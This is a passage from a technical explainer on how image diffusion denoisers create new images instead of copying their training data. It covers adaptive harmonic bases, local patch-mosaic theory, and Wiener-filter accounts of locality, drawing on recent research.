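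A basis can be sparser if it adapts to the image. The sparsest possible basis for a clean image x has x itself, scaled to length 1, as its first pattern, so a single coefficient describes the whole image. But choosing that basis requires knowing x already, and building it from the noisy image instead would keep all the noise. The basis therefore has to be built from a collection of patterns small enough for the noisy image to guide the choice. According to a theorem cited by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, if the number of available patterns grows only as a power of the number of pixels, the basis that best fits the noisy image gives the same slope as one chosen with knowledge of the clean image. The difficulty is finding a small collection of patterns that suits photographs.

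### Patterns in faces

Kadkhodaie and colleagues computed the eigenvectors of a U-Net trained on 100,000 faces, using a test face with noise of σ = 0.15 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The eigenvectors were patterns that oscillated along the contours of the face and across its smooth regions, and those with smaller eigenvalues oscillated faster. The clean face's coefficients in this basis fell off quickly, so its representation was sparse. The researchers named this a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis (GAHB), "harmonic" because the patterns resemble the overtones of a vibrating string.

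An and colleagues found the same kind of patterns in their standard colour U-Net when they trained it on 100,000 images instead of ten.

For larger images, the full Jacobian takes too much memory, but finding its leading eigenvectors requires only its product with a few patterns. Graikos and colleagues approximate each product by running the denoiser on y and on y plus a small amount of the pattern, then taking the difference. Repeating this step on the rescaled result turns a random pattern into the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (2023) also computes leading eigenvectors without storing the full Jacobian, and applies the method to a network trained on faces. Some of the eigenvectors changed the colour of a moustache, the thickness of the lips or how far the mouth was open. As the covariance formula predicts, the noise had made these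 features uncertain.

The harmonic patterns in faces might come from a bias in the network, or they might be optimal for denoising faces, since any near-optimal denoiser has a Jacobian close to the covariance of the possible clean faces. To separate the two explanations, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained networks on artificial images for which the optimal denoiser is at least partly known.

### Smooth contours

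Their first artificial images consist of two smoothly shaded regions separated by a smooth curve. A number α sets how smooth the shading and the curve are. When α is a whole number, it is roughly the number of times one can differentiate them. Alexander Korostelev and Alexandre Tsybakov proved that the best possible slope for these images is α/(α+1) when each denoiser is judged by its worst case.

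Standard wavelets, which are small oscillating patterns with square outlines, don't reach this slope when α is above 1. It takes many of them to cover an edge, and thresholding keeps the noise in each one. If the patterns are 1/64 as wide as the image, an edge that crosses the image needs about 64 of them. Patterns of the same width but 1/8 as long as the image is wide could follow a curve with α = 2 using only about eight. Rougher curves need shorter patterns, so the best length depends on α. Bandlets, a family of geometry-adaptive harmonic bases that Gabriel Peyré and Stéphane Mallat developed, reach the best slope by using elongated patterns chosen to fit each image.

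Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained U-Nets on 100,000 of these images for several values of α. The slopes closely matched the theoretical optimum, and the eigenvectors were oscillations within the two regions and along the boundary. A plain convolutional network gave similar results. When the researchers made only the boundary smoother, the oscillations spread further along it, as expected if the basis adapts to the boundary's smoothness.

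Cuvelle-Magar and Mallat confirmed the slopes for α between 1 and 2 with a U-Net on images of 128 × 128 pixels. For wavelet thresholding, the slope stayed at 1/2 for every α. Bandlets work because they are elongated, but the filters in a U-Net are typically squares of 3 × 3 pixels. Cuvelle-Magar and Mallat point out that no one has explained mathematically how the network does as well as bandlets with such filters.

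As a possible step towards one, they built a denoiser that applies one set of square wavelets to the image, takes absolute values and applies a second set to the result. It then searches for an image in which some of these outputs are small overall and others are large. In their simulations, this denoiser also reached the best slope for every α they tried. The general claim that it always does so is a conjecture, but the simulations suggest that two layers of simple filters with a nonlinear step between them can exploit smooth contours.

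### Disks and shuffled faces

Networks' success on images with smooth contours shows that they can learn harmonic bases when those bases suit the images. If networks prefer harmonic bases, they should also learn them for images that call for different ones. To test this, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a U-Net on 100,000 images of a single disk. The images differed in only five ways: the disk's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and the brightness of the background.

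At low noise, the optimal denoiser for these images needs only five patterns, one for each kind of change. Five eigenvalues should be close to 1 and the rest close to 0, which gives an error of about 5σ² and a slope of 1.

The network's five leading eigenvectors closely matched these patterns. But it also kept patterns that oscillated along the edge of the disk and across the background. These extra patterns let noise through without helping to describe any disk, and the network kept more of them as the noise fell, so its slope was below 1. Networks trained on a single face at different brightnesses, or on sine waves with different phases and intensities, also kept unnecessary harmonic patterns.

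This is the clearest evidence for a preference, because nothing in the training images required the extra patterns. It also suggests how a preference can lead to new images. Adding a pattern that oscillates along the edge of a disk moves the edge slightly outwards in some places and inwards in others. The network lets such patterns through, so it treats slightly wavy disks as possible images, although every disk in its training set was round. This is a mistake for disks, but it may be a good guess for natural objects, whose outlines vary in many small ways.

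In the last test, Kadkhodaie and colleagues applied the same random rearrangement to the pixels of every face. In principle this makes denoising no harder, since a denoiser could put the pixels back in order, denoise the face and shuffle the pixels again. But the network's error was much higher than on ordinary faces, and the slope was much lower. Convolutional networks depend on neighbouring pixels being related, and the shuffling had destroyed that relation.

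Even so, when the researchers put the pixels of the eigenvectors back in order, they saw patterns adapted to the face, though noisier and less well aligned with its features than before. The network must have learned these patterns from the statistics of the faces. A preference for smooth patterns among neighbouring pixels can't have produced them, because the neighbours in its input were unrelated. So the harmonic patterns come partly from the images, and the architecture makes them easier to learn.

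### What the account leaves open

Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. Deciding whether a set of eigenvectors counts as one is therefore partly a visual judgement, and it is hard to say which results would refute the claim that networks prefer such bases. They suggest that convolutions naturally produce sine waves, and that the adaptation to contours comes from the rectifiers, the steps in the network that set negative values to zero. Their account may apply only to convolutional networks, since An and colleagues did not find such patterns in a diffusion transformer.

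The analysis also has a practical limitation, because finding the basis for an image requires a trained network. It describes how that network responds near one noisy image, but it can't predict from the training set which picture the network will generate from a given starting noise. Kamb and Ganguli's formulas can do this for some convolutional networks.

Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, also object that the Jacobian shows which patterns a network has learned but not how its parts produce them. They built a denoiser simple enough to trace. It describes an image x as a sum of features from a learned dictionary Φ, with a list of strengths z, and finds the strengths that minimise

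‖x − Φz‖² / 2σ² + γ(σ) (Σᵢ λᵢ|zᵢ| + ½ zᵀMz)

The first term makes the features add up to something close to the noisy image. The sum over i keeps most strengths at zero (here λᵢ is a learned penalty, not an eigenvalue). The matrix M makes some features more likely to occur together and others less likely, and γ(σ) sets how strong this effect is at each noise level.

After training on natural scenes, most of the features looked like short edges, and M linked edges that lay along a common line. A small change to one active edge spread through these links to other active edges on the same contour, then to their neighbours. Inactive edges blocked the spread. Together, these effects produced eigenvectors that oscillated along contours, much like those of a U-Net. The model also removed noise about as well as a U-Net with the same number of parameters.

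Yun and colleagues argue that combinations of these patterns can bend or shift a contour without breaking it, so a finite training set can support an unlimited number of new shapes. In a version of the model trained on faces, more than 30% of the features had almost no direct connection to the pixels. Removing these features' links made denoising worse at high noise, and the eigenvectors no longer coordinated distant parts of the face, such as by moving both eyes together. The model shows one way contour-following patterns can arise, but a U-Net may produce them differently.

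### Preferences before training

If the architecture causes a preference, some sign of it should be present before training starts. Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2026), in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, looked for it in networks with random weights. They define a network's average geometry as

G = E[F(x, σ) F(x, σ)ᵀ]

where F is the network's output, and the average runs over random starting weights and noise levels. The eigenvectors of G with large eigenvalues are the patterns that untrained networks tend to output most strongly. For a small U-Net, Floros and colleagues estimated G from a million random networks. The eigenvectors were harmonic, with low frequencies at the large eigenvalues. When the input was a noisy photograph instead of a blank image, they followed its contours. Something like a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis therefore exists in a U-Net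 that has never seen an image.

Floros and colleagues conjecture that G predicts what a network will learn well. Data that vary along eigenvectors of G with small eigenvalues should be easier to model than data that vary along those with large ones. They support this with a calculation for linear networks, in which using a random sample of data at each training step makes the weights fluctuate around the best solution. The fluctuations are larger for eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

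To test the conjecture, they trained separate networks on artificial datasets of 16 × 16 images, with each dataset varying along a single eigenvector. Accuracy followed the predicted trend in both a U-Net and a diffusion transformer. They then rotated real datasets in pixel space, a step that loses no information, so that the main variations lined up with either the smallest or the largest eigenvalues. On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and small celebrity faces, alignment with the smallest eigenvalues brought the distribution of generated images closest to the true one. Without rotation, many of the handwriting model's samples contained no digit.

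These results complicate the idea that convolutional networks are naturally suited to photographs. Photographs vary most at low frequencies, which by this measure are the hardest for a U-Net, and rotating the data gave better results than keeping its natural alignment. But Floros and colleagues used small networks with 10,000 training images, and they don't expect their measure of distance between distributions to track how good the images look. The conjecture concerns fidelity, so it isn't directly about when a network will copy.

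### Sparse features inside the network

Harmonic patterns describe small changes around one image, but a denoiser also has to recognise what the noisy image shows. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, looked for this information inside a U-Net trained on ImageNet photographs of 64 × 64 pixels, without labels. Each layer of a U-Net produces a stack of maps called channels, each of which responds to one feature across the image. The researchers averaged each channel over all positions, which gives one number per channel, and measured how many channels were active with the ratio

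(Σ aᵢ)² / (d Σ aᵢ²)

where aᵢ is the average of channel i and d is the number of channels. If k channels are equally active and the others are silent, the ratio is k/d.

Activity spread over more channels in the first half of the network, then became concentrated in fewer in the middle block and second half. This suggests that the network first extracts features and then removes noise by suppressing the channels that mostly carry it, as classical methods suppress small coefficients. A typical image used the equivalent of 20 to 30% of the 512 channels in the middle block. Some of these channels responded to most images, while others specialised in patterns such as dog faces, birds on branches or regular grids.

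To find out what information the 512 averages contain, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli generated new images constrained to have the same averages as a given photograph. The new images shared the photograph's overall layout and kinds of detail, but the details differed in position and form. When the researchers grouped photographs by these averages, the groups reflected the general look of a scene more than which objects it contained. For example, photographs of dogs fell into groups by pose rather than breed.

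## What can a denoiser generate if it sees only small patches?

In work posted in December 2024, Kamb and Ganguli derive their formulas without training a network. They start from two properties of convolutional networks, locality and translation equivariance, and calculate the best denoiser that has both. Its formula is much like that of the empirical optimal denoiser, but sampling with it produces new images. These images closely match what many trained convolutional networks generate from the same noise.

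### Two constraints

Write y(p) for the value of a noisy image y at pixel p, and patch(y, p) for the square of P × P pixels centred on p. A local denoiser has the form

D(y)(p) = f_p(patch(y, p))

The function f_p may differ from one pixel to the next. A denoiser is translation equivariant if

D(Ty) = T D(y)

for every shift T, where pixels that leave the image on one side come back on the opposite side. A denoiser with both properties applies a single function f at every pixel:

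D(y)(p) = f(patch(y, p))

A convolutional network with a receptive field of P × P pixels has this form for any weights, provided it uses circular padding, which treats opposite borders of the image as joined.

### The best denoiser under each constraint

An equivariant denoiser's output for one noisy image determines its outputs for all shifted versions of that image. If equivariance is the only constraint, the denoiser reaches its lowest loss by treating every shifted version of every training image as a training image too. A picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024 shifted versions, so CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs become about 51 million. The formula is otherwise the same, so sampling ends at one of these 51 million images, which differs from a training photograph at most in its position.

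*An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) points out that an unrestricted denoiser would learn the same function if its training set included all the shifted copies.

Locality changes more. The training loss is a sum of squared errors over pixels, and a local denoiser has a separate function f_p for each pixel, so each pixel poses its own regression problem. The input is a noisy patch and the target is the clean value at its centre. As before, the best answer is the average of the possible clean values, weighted by their probability given the input. The noise is independent at each pixel, so the patch of training image xᵢ at p turns into patch(y, p) with a density proportional to

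exp(−‖patch(y, p) − patch(xᵢ, p)‖²/2σ²)

Bayes' rule converts these densities into weights, as it did for whole images. Kamb and Ganguli use the name "local score (LS) machine" for a sampler built on the result.

With both constraints, the denoiser must use the same function f at every pixel. Every patch of every training image is therefore an example in the same regression problem, so the average runs over positions as well as images. The result is the equivariant local score (ELS) machine. The table compares the four denoisers. In each row, the weights are proportional to the expression in the last column and add up to 1.

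| Constraint | Output at pixel p | Weight proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| None (empirical optimal denoiser) | average of xᵢ(p) over images i | exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) |
| Equivariance | average of (Txᵢ)(p) over images i and shifts T | exp(−‖y − Txᵢ‖²/2σ²) |
| Locality (LS) | average of xᵢ(p) over images i | exp(−‖patch(y, p) − patch(xᵢ, p)‖²/2σ²) |
| Both (ELS) | average of xᵢ(q) over images i and positions q | exp(−‖patch(y, p) − patch(xᵢ, q)‖²/2σ²) |

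Without locality, all pixels share one set of weights, so they all move towards the same training image. With locality, each pixel has its own set, so the feedback that leads to copying still operates, but separately in different parts of the picture. Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same patch and usually move towards the same training image, while distant pixels can move towards different ones.

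The LS machine can therefore combine the eyes from one photograph with the chin from another, but each stays in its original position. The ELS machine can also move them, so a leaf from the bottom left of one picture can supply pixels at the top right of a new one.

### What borders reveal about position

Most convolutional networks pad the image with zeros instead of joining opposite borders. A noisy image almost never contains an exact zero, so the zeros in a patch show how far the patch is from each border. The best denoiser then gives weight only to training patches with zeros in the same places.

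With 3 × 3 patches in a 32 × 32 image, the denoiser can use patches from 900 positions in each training image for an interior pixel. For an edge pixel, it can use only the 30 positions along the same edge, and for a corner pixel, only the same corner. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) therefore divides the positions into four sets: centre, horizontal edge, vertical edge and corner.

Wider patches reach the border from further inside the image. If the patches are 17 pixels wide, only those centered on the middle 16 × 16 pixels contain no zeros, so the patches around the other three quarters of the pixels contain some information about position. The ELS machine with borders therefore falls between the fully equivariant version, which has no information about position, and the LS machine, which has a separate function for each position.

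This information visibly affects the generated images. When Kamb and Ganguli used circular padding with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, both the formula and a trained network produced images that looked more like textures of pen strokes than separate digits. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) made the same change to a U-Net trained on faces, and the network no longer used location when generating samples.

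### Why the patches must shrink

The formulas don't specify the patch size P. Kamb and Ganguli reduce it during sampling because no single size works well at every noise level.

At high noise, small patches contain too little information. Averaging the 9 pixels of a 3 × 3 patch reduces the noise by a factor of 3, while averaging the 289 pixels of a 17 × 17 patch reduces it by a factor of 17. Only the larger patch can reveal a faint difference between a light and a dark region.

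At low noise, wide patches lead to copying. The table shows how much weight the wrong image typically receives relative to the right one in the earlier example, where two colour images differ by 0.5 in every value and the noise has σ = 2.

| Patch size | Number of values | Relative weight of the wrong image |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (whole image) | 3,072 | 10⁻⁴² |
| 17 × 17 | 867 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 3 × 3 | 27 | 0.4 |

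With 17 × 17 patches, one training patch has nearly all the weight. The patches around two neighbouring pixels share 16 of their 17 columns, so their best matches usually lie side by side in the same training image, and the sampler copies a large piece of it. With 3 × 3 patches, many training patches remain plausible matches. Kamb and Ganguli argue in their conference talk that shrinking the patches as the noise falls keeps the sampler from memorizing.

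They could not derive the right patch sizes from theory, so they estimated them from trained networks. For each noise level, they chose the P for which the formula best matched the network's outputs. The best P was large at the start of sampling and fell to 3 by the end. They fitted no other part of the theory to the networks. They suggest that a network may use the widest patches it can without having to represent too many separate training patches.

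In *Localized Diffusion Models*, Gottwald, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyse a related trade-off for data in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. A wider neighbourhood captures more of the relevant information, but learning a function of more variables takes more examples. In their theory and in tests on time series, a moderate width gave the lowest overall error. This result supports an intermediate patch size in general but doesn't predict the sizes that Kamb and Ganguli measured.

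### Where sampling ends

The empirical optimal denoiser leads to a training image. Kamb and Ganguli prove a corresponding result for the local formulas. Suppose that the sample and its speed of change both approach finite limits as the noise goes to zero. Then every pixel of the final image y satisfies

y(p) = xᵢ(q)

where patch(xᵢ, q) is the training patch closest to patch(y, p). In words, each generated pixel equals the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. For the LS machine, q must equal p. With zero-padded borders, only training patches with the same arrangement of zeros count.

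As σ approaches zero, the nearest patch receives all the weight, so the denoiser's output at p approaches the centre of that patch. The sampler changes y(p) at the rate (y(p) − D(y)(p))/σ. If y(p) − D(y)(p) did not also approach zero, this rate would grow without limit, which contradicts the assumption.

Kamb and Ganguli call images with this property locally consistent patch mosaics. The sampler takes each pixel from the centre of the training patch that best matches the pixel's surroundings, rather than pasting in whole patches. The rest of that patch doesn't have to match the surroundings exactly, only more closely than any other training patch does.

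Older image-processing methods work in a similar way. Kamb and Ganguli mention a texture-synthesis algorithm, published by Alexei Efros and Thomas Leung in 1999, that extends a sample of a texture such as brickwork one pixel at a time. For each empty pixel, it looks for places in the sample whose surroundings resemble the pixels already filled in, and copies the centre of one of them. The ELS machine instead revises all pixels together, many times, as the noise falls. Nguyen and colleagues compare one step of the ELS machine with non-local means, a denoising method from 2005 that averages pixels with similar surroundings. Non-local means takes those pixels from the noisy image, while the ELS machine takes them from the training set.

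### One black image and one white image

Kamb and Ganguli illustrate the theorem with a training set of two images, one entirely black and one entirely white. Let black be −1 and white +1, and use 3 × 3 patches with circular padding. All patches within a training image are identical, so the LS and ELS machines are the same. If S(p) is the sum of the nine values in patch(y, p), the weighted average simplifies to

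D(y)(p) = tanh(S(p)/σ²)

This is the formula for the training set of −1 and +1, with the sum over a patch in place of a single value. Without the locality constraint, the sum would run over the whole image, so every pixel would have the same output and the generated image would be all black or all white.

As the noise vanishes, tanh(S/σ²) approaches +1 where S is positive and −1 where it is negative. The theorem therefore reduces to a majority rule in which each pixel must match the colour of at least five of the nine pixels in its patch, counting itself.

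Vertical stripes two pixels wide satisfy this. One neighbouring column has the same colour as the centre and the other has the opposite colour, so six of the nine pixels match the centre. In stripes one pixel wide, both neighbouring columns have the opposite colour and only three pixels match. The table shows other patterns.

| Pattern | Pixels matching the centre | Locally consistent? |
|---|---|---|
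| One colour throughout | 9 of 9 | yes |
| Stripes two pixels wide | 6 of 9 | yes |
| Chequerboard of single pixels | 5 of 9 | yes |
| Corner of a large rectangle | 4 of 9 | no |
| Stripes one pixel wide | 3 of 9 | no |
| Single dot | 1 of 9 | no |

The chequerboard shows how weak the condition is. Each of its patches differs from the nearest training patch in four of nine pixels, but the chequerboard still passes because the other training patch is even further away.

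The number of consistent images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For example, a black 4 × 4 square on a white background is consistent if its four corner pixels are made white, because each pixel on the outline of the remaining shape then has at least five black pixels in its patch. A 32 × 32 image has room for 25 cells of 6 × 6 pixels, and each cell can contain this shape or stay white without affecting the others. This shape alone therefore gives at least 2²⁵, or about 34 million, consistent images. A 64 × 64 image has room for 100 cells, which gives at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, consistent images.

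Every image in this count is a possible output. Once the noise is low and the sample is near one of these images, the formula moves each pixel towards its colour in that image. But the theorem gives no probabilities, and some consistent images may almost never appear. Real samplers also take steps of finite size, and Kamb and Ganguli found that large steps left a few pixels that broke the majority rule.

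All these images are new, but how faithful they are depends on the true distribution. If that distribution contains only the all-black and all-white images, every mosaic is an error.

### How regions form

The black-and-white example also shows that broad regions of one colour start to emerge from noise before fine patterns do. While S(p)/σ² is small, the denoiser's output, tanh(S(p)/σ²), is approximately S(p)/σ². A pattern grows when this output is stronger than the pattern itself, and shrinks otherwise. In a patch of one colour, S(p) is nine times the value at the centre, so the pattern starts to grow when σ falls below 3. For stripes two pixels wide, S(p) is three times the central value and growth starts at about σ = 1.7. For a chequerboard, S(p) equals the central value and growth starts at σ = 1. For stripes one pixel wide, S(p) has the opposite sign to the centre, so the denoiser always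 weakens them.

*How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (Ambrogioni, 2026) develops this into a general account based on the physics of phase transitions. For the empirical optimal denoiser, the first pattern to grow from a blank image is a training image or a combination of several. A local, equivariant denoiser can't single out such a pattern, because its Jacobian at a blank image is a convolution, whose eigenvectors are sine waves. The lowest-frequency waves start growing first, and in a large image a band of others follows almost at once. The more pixels the patch contains, the higher the noise level at which this growth starts.

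Ambrogioni found signs of the same process in a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and in a large model trained on ImageNet. In both models, the resistance to slow waves weakened as patterns began to form. Steering the sampler towards a requested class worked better at this stage than at random times, which suggests that the stage affects what the picture will show.

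Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, ask how far the influence of one pixel extends. Effective field theory is a method from physics for describing a system at large distances with only a few quantities. For a smoothly varying image with 3 × 3 patches, the sum in the formula is approximately

S ≈ 9y + 3∇²y

The first term makes values grow. The second pulls each pixel towards the average of its neighbours, so at the start of sampling, correlations between pixels spread like heat through a metal plate. The square of the distance they cover grows in proportion to 1/(1 + σ²), the share of the image in the noisy mixture. At the end of sampling, correlations stop spreading, and each pixel's value moves straight to that of the centre pixel in its nearest training patch. The distance over which pixels remain correlated is proportional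 to the patch width.

To test this, Neogi and Iqbal trained a small convolutional network on the all-black and all-white images. Correlations at different times followed a single curve once distance was rescaled as the theory requires. The correlations spread at the speed predicted for 5 × 5 patches, but this is only a rough check because the network's effective patch size changes during sampling. A network trained on MNIST followed the same rule early in sampling, though less well at large distances.

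Ambrogioni describes the start of pattern formation as a phase transition, but Neogi and Iqbal see no sharp boundary between spreading and settling in their example. Image size explains some of the disagreement, because Ambrogioni's argument concerns very large images and a transition in a small image is always gradual.

### When small patches are enough

Kamb and Ganguli calculate what a local denoiser generates. In *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2026, first released in 2025), Hu, Liu and colleagues ask when a local denoiser would be accurate. They divide an image into a pixel A, a surrounding region B and everything further away, C. The conditional mutual information I(A; C | B) measures how much information C adds about A once B is known. If it is zero, the score at A depends only on A and B, and a local denoiser loses no accuracy.

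On MNIST, they estimated that this quantity is small for clean digits, because a pixel's neighbours almost determine its value. It is zero for pure noise, where pixels are independent. It peaks in between, at mixtures of roughly 30 to 40% noise, where the noise hides nearby details but distant parts of the digit still provide clues. Fashion-MNIST also has such a peak.

Hu and colleagues then generated digits with two kinds of network, one that used the whole image and one that used only patches of 7 × 7 pixels. The patch network alone produced nothing recognisable. When the whole-image network replaced it only for mixtures with 20 to 50% noise, the digits were as good as those the whole-image network produced alone. When the patch network handled that range and the whole-image network handled the rest, many digits were unreadable. Long-range information therefore matters mainly during a short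 part of sampling. Hu and colleagues define two distributions as belonging to the same phase if local steps can turn each into the other along the same path, and they describe the short interval as a transition between the phase of pure noise and the phase of the data.

This finding is compatible with Kamb and Ganguli's schedule, in which the patches are widest at the very start, because the two groups measured different things. Kamb and Ganguli looked for the patch size that best imitates a network, while Hu and colleagues measured how much a small patch harms the result. A network may use wide patches at high noise even if it gains little from them.

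*Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason for the short interval. In a collection of zebra and leopard pictures, stripes in one part of a picture predict stripes in another because both follow from the species. While the species is undecided, the denoiser has to coordinate distant parts of the picture, but it no longer has to once nearby pixels reveal the species. Liu and colleagues prove that the interval in which small patches fail lies within the interval in which the picture's class is decided. The proof assumes that the class accounts for at least a fixed fraction of the conditional mutual information at every noise level.

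This assumption is plausible for species, but it can fail for other labels. If the label is the number of objects in a picture, knowing it makes distant parts more dependent, because more objects on the left then means fewer on the right. Liu and colleagues also give conditions under which both intervals shrink to a single point as images get larger, which would make the change a true phase transition.

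### What the formulas leave out

Local consistency does not directly constrain pixels that are far apart. Information can travel across the image over many steps, but late in sampling the patches are only a few pixels wide. Distant regions can then each develop into a plausible sleeve, even if the shirt already has two. The theorem allows such an image, and trained networks do generate shirts with three sleeves.

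The formulas also lack a property that the empirical optimal denoiser has. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for a typical training set, the ELS formula is not the optimal denoiser for any distribution of images. The black-and-white example makes this easy to see. The output at pixel p changes with a nearby pixel q at the rate

(1 − tanh²(S(p)/σ²)) / σ²

while the output at q changes with p at the same rate with S(q) in place of S(p). The two rates usually differ, so the Jacobian is not symmetric, as it would be for an optimal denoiser. The ELS machine therefore doesn't reverse the forward process for any set of images. That rules out the short argument that identified the endpoints of the exact flow, and it is why the convergence theorem has to assume that the sample settles down.

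The theory also assumes that training finds the best function the constraints allow. Levine and Weiss tested whether the constraints alone determine the output. They trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and started generation from the same noise. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times, generated fairly realistic new faces. A version that shrinks it four times, and so has a larger receptive field, mostly copied training faces. A version that shrinks it only twice produced distorted faces. These results fit the theory, which predicts copying when patches cover the whole image and poor coordination when they are small.

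The fourth result does not match the formulas' prediction. A U-Net with the standard receptive field but fewer channels generated blurred faces. The formulas predict the same output for it as for the standard U-Net, because both have the same locality and equivariance constraints. With fewer channels, the network presumably couldn't represent the best local function. The formulas therefore describe networks with enough capacity and training to come close to that function.

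Levine and Weiss also show that a network can avoid copying without locality. They trained fully connected networks, which have no locality, on the same number of faces and varied the width of the hidden layers. With 1,000 units the network copied its training images, but with 500 or 100 it generated new, less detailed ones. Locality doesn't guarantee good new images either. Simple polynomial denoisers still failed to generate them when restricted to patches that shrank as the noise fell.

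The U-Nets that Kamb and Ganguli tested have receptive fields larger than the 32 × 32 images they were trained on, so each output pixel can depend on the whole image, which the constraint rules out. Yet by the end of sampling, each output pixel depended almost entirely on the 3 × 3 pixels around it.

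## Does locality come from the network or from the images?

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the locality of their trained U-Nets to convolution, which combines neighbouring pixels. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute it to the images instead. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a good denoiser of any architecture will rely on neighbouring pixels.

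Transformers are a reason to take this view seriously, because they too generate new images even though attention is not restricted to neighbouring pixels. Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, that several different network architectures share a bias towards local information.

### The best linear denoiser

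Lukoianov and colleagues base their argument on the Wiener filter, which has no network in it. Let μ be the average training image and Σ the covariance, a table of how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. A linear denoiser has the form D(y) = Ay + b. The best b is μ − Aμ, which makes the error zero on average, and the remaining squared error is

tr[A(Σ + σ²I)Aᵀ − 2AΣ + Σ]

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix. Setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives A(Σ + σ²I) = Σ, so the Wiener filter is

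D(y) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ)

The eigenvectors of Σ are called principal components, and the eigenvalue λ_k is the variance of the images along component k. The filter multiplies each component of y − μ by

λ_k / (λ_k + σ²)

This is the oracle's shrinkage factor, except that the squared coefficient is averaged over all images instead of taken from one. The filter leaves components that vary much more than the noise almost unchanged and removes those that vary much less. If the images follow a Gaussian distribution, no denoiser has a lower expected error than this filter, as *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) notes.

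An image of two pixels shows how correlation produces locality. Suppose each pixel has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The principal components are the sum and the difference of the two pixels, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. The table shows how the filter estimates one of the pixels.

| Noise level σ | Weight on the pixel itself | Weight on the other pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
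| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

At heavy noise, the filter weights both pixels almost equally, because their clean values are similar and averaging them reduces the noise. At light noise, it relies mostly on the pixel's own value, which is a better estimate of the clean value than the other pixel's. If the correlation were zero, the other pixel would get no weight at any noise level.

### Why the neighbourhood shrinks

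For a whole photograph, suppose that the statistics are the same everywhere, so the covariance of two pixels depends only on the displacement between them. The principal components are then sine waves. Let P(k) be the variance of a wave with frequency k, which engineers call its power. In natural images, power falls off roughly as A/k², where A is a constant, so slow waves are much stronger than fast ones. The shrinkage factor becomes

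(A/k²) / (A/k² + σ²) = 1 / (1 + ℓ²k²), with ℓ = σ/√A

The filter keeps waves that are long compared with ℓ and removes shorter ones. If the image is treated as continuous, each output pixel is then a weighted average of the noisy pixel values. The weight at distance r from the output pixel is proportional to K₀(r/ℓ), where K₀ is a modified Bessel function that falls roughly exponentially at large distances. About 40% of the total weight lies within a distance ℓ, 72% within 2ℓ and 95% within 4ℓ.

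Since ℓ is proportional to σ, halving the noise halves the width of the neighbourhood. The Wiener filter is therefore local, and its neighbourhood shrinks during sampling. Kamb and Ganguli had to measure both properties in trained networks, but here both follow from the images' power spectrum, without a convolutional network.

Real photographs depart slightly from the 1/k² rule. Hunt and colleagues write the power as A/k^α, with α about 1.7 to 1.9 for natural images, and obtain a width of (σ²/A)^(1/α). The width therefore grows as σ to a power between about 1.05 and 1.2, so it is still close to proportional to σ.

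They also compare this width with the largest patch that a local formula can use without copying. At high noise, each pixel supplies information in proportion to 1/σ², so a patch of L × L pixels supplies an amount proportional to L²/σ². Copying starts when this exceeds ln N, where N is the number of training images, which gives a critical patch size of

L ∝ σ √(ln N)

When power falls as 1/k², the patch size needed for good linear denoising and the patch size at which copying starts shrink together as the noise falls. A local denoiser can then use a patch wide enough to work well without memorizing, and larger images do not require more training data. If the exponent α is 2 − ε instead, ln N, the log of the number of training images, has to grow as the image width to the power ε. For example, with ε = 0.2, an image 32 times as wide needs about twice the ln N, which means squaring the number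 of training images. This increase is large, but much smaller than one exponential in the number of pixels. On small faces, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, Hunt and colleagues found that the two patch sizes changed with the noise in much the same way.

### What trained networks respond to

To test whether trained networks behave like the Wiener filter, Lukoianov and colleagues measured sensitivity maps. A map shows how strongly one output pixel responds to each input pixel, so it is one row of the Jacobian drawn as an image. They trained a U-Net without attention layers and a diffusion transformer on CIFAR-10, and averaged the maps for the centre pixel over 32 samples. Both networks responded to a broad region at high noise and a small one at low noise. At each noise level, their maps resembled each other and the corresponding row of the filter.

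The empirical optimal denoiser had a similar map only at high noise. At low noise its sensitivity became extremely large, because a small change in the input can switch the output from one training image to another.

Some of the similarity depends on how the researchers drew the maps. They rescaled each map separately, which shows its shape but not its strength, and the maps looked less local when rescaled together. Networks trained to predict the noise instead of the clean image had much narrower maps at high noise, which Lukoianov and colleagues attribute to numerical error. Averaging also hides how the response varies between images, including any harmonic patterns that follow a particular image's contours.

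Networks trained on more specialised images did not have simple local maps. In CelebA-HQ, a collection of faces with the same size and position, the two eyes usually look alike, so each contains information about the other. The map for a pixel near the left eye had a complicated shape that reflected such correlations, and the map for a pixel near the centre of the face looked different, so no single square patch describes both.

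### Adding a letter to every photograph

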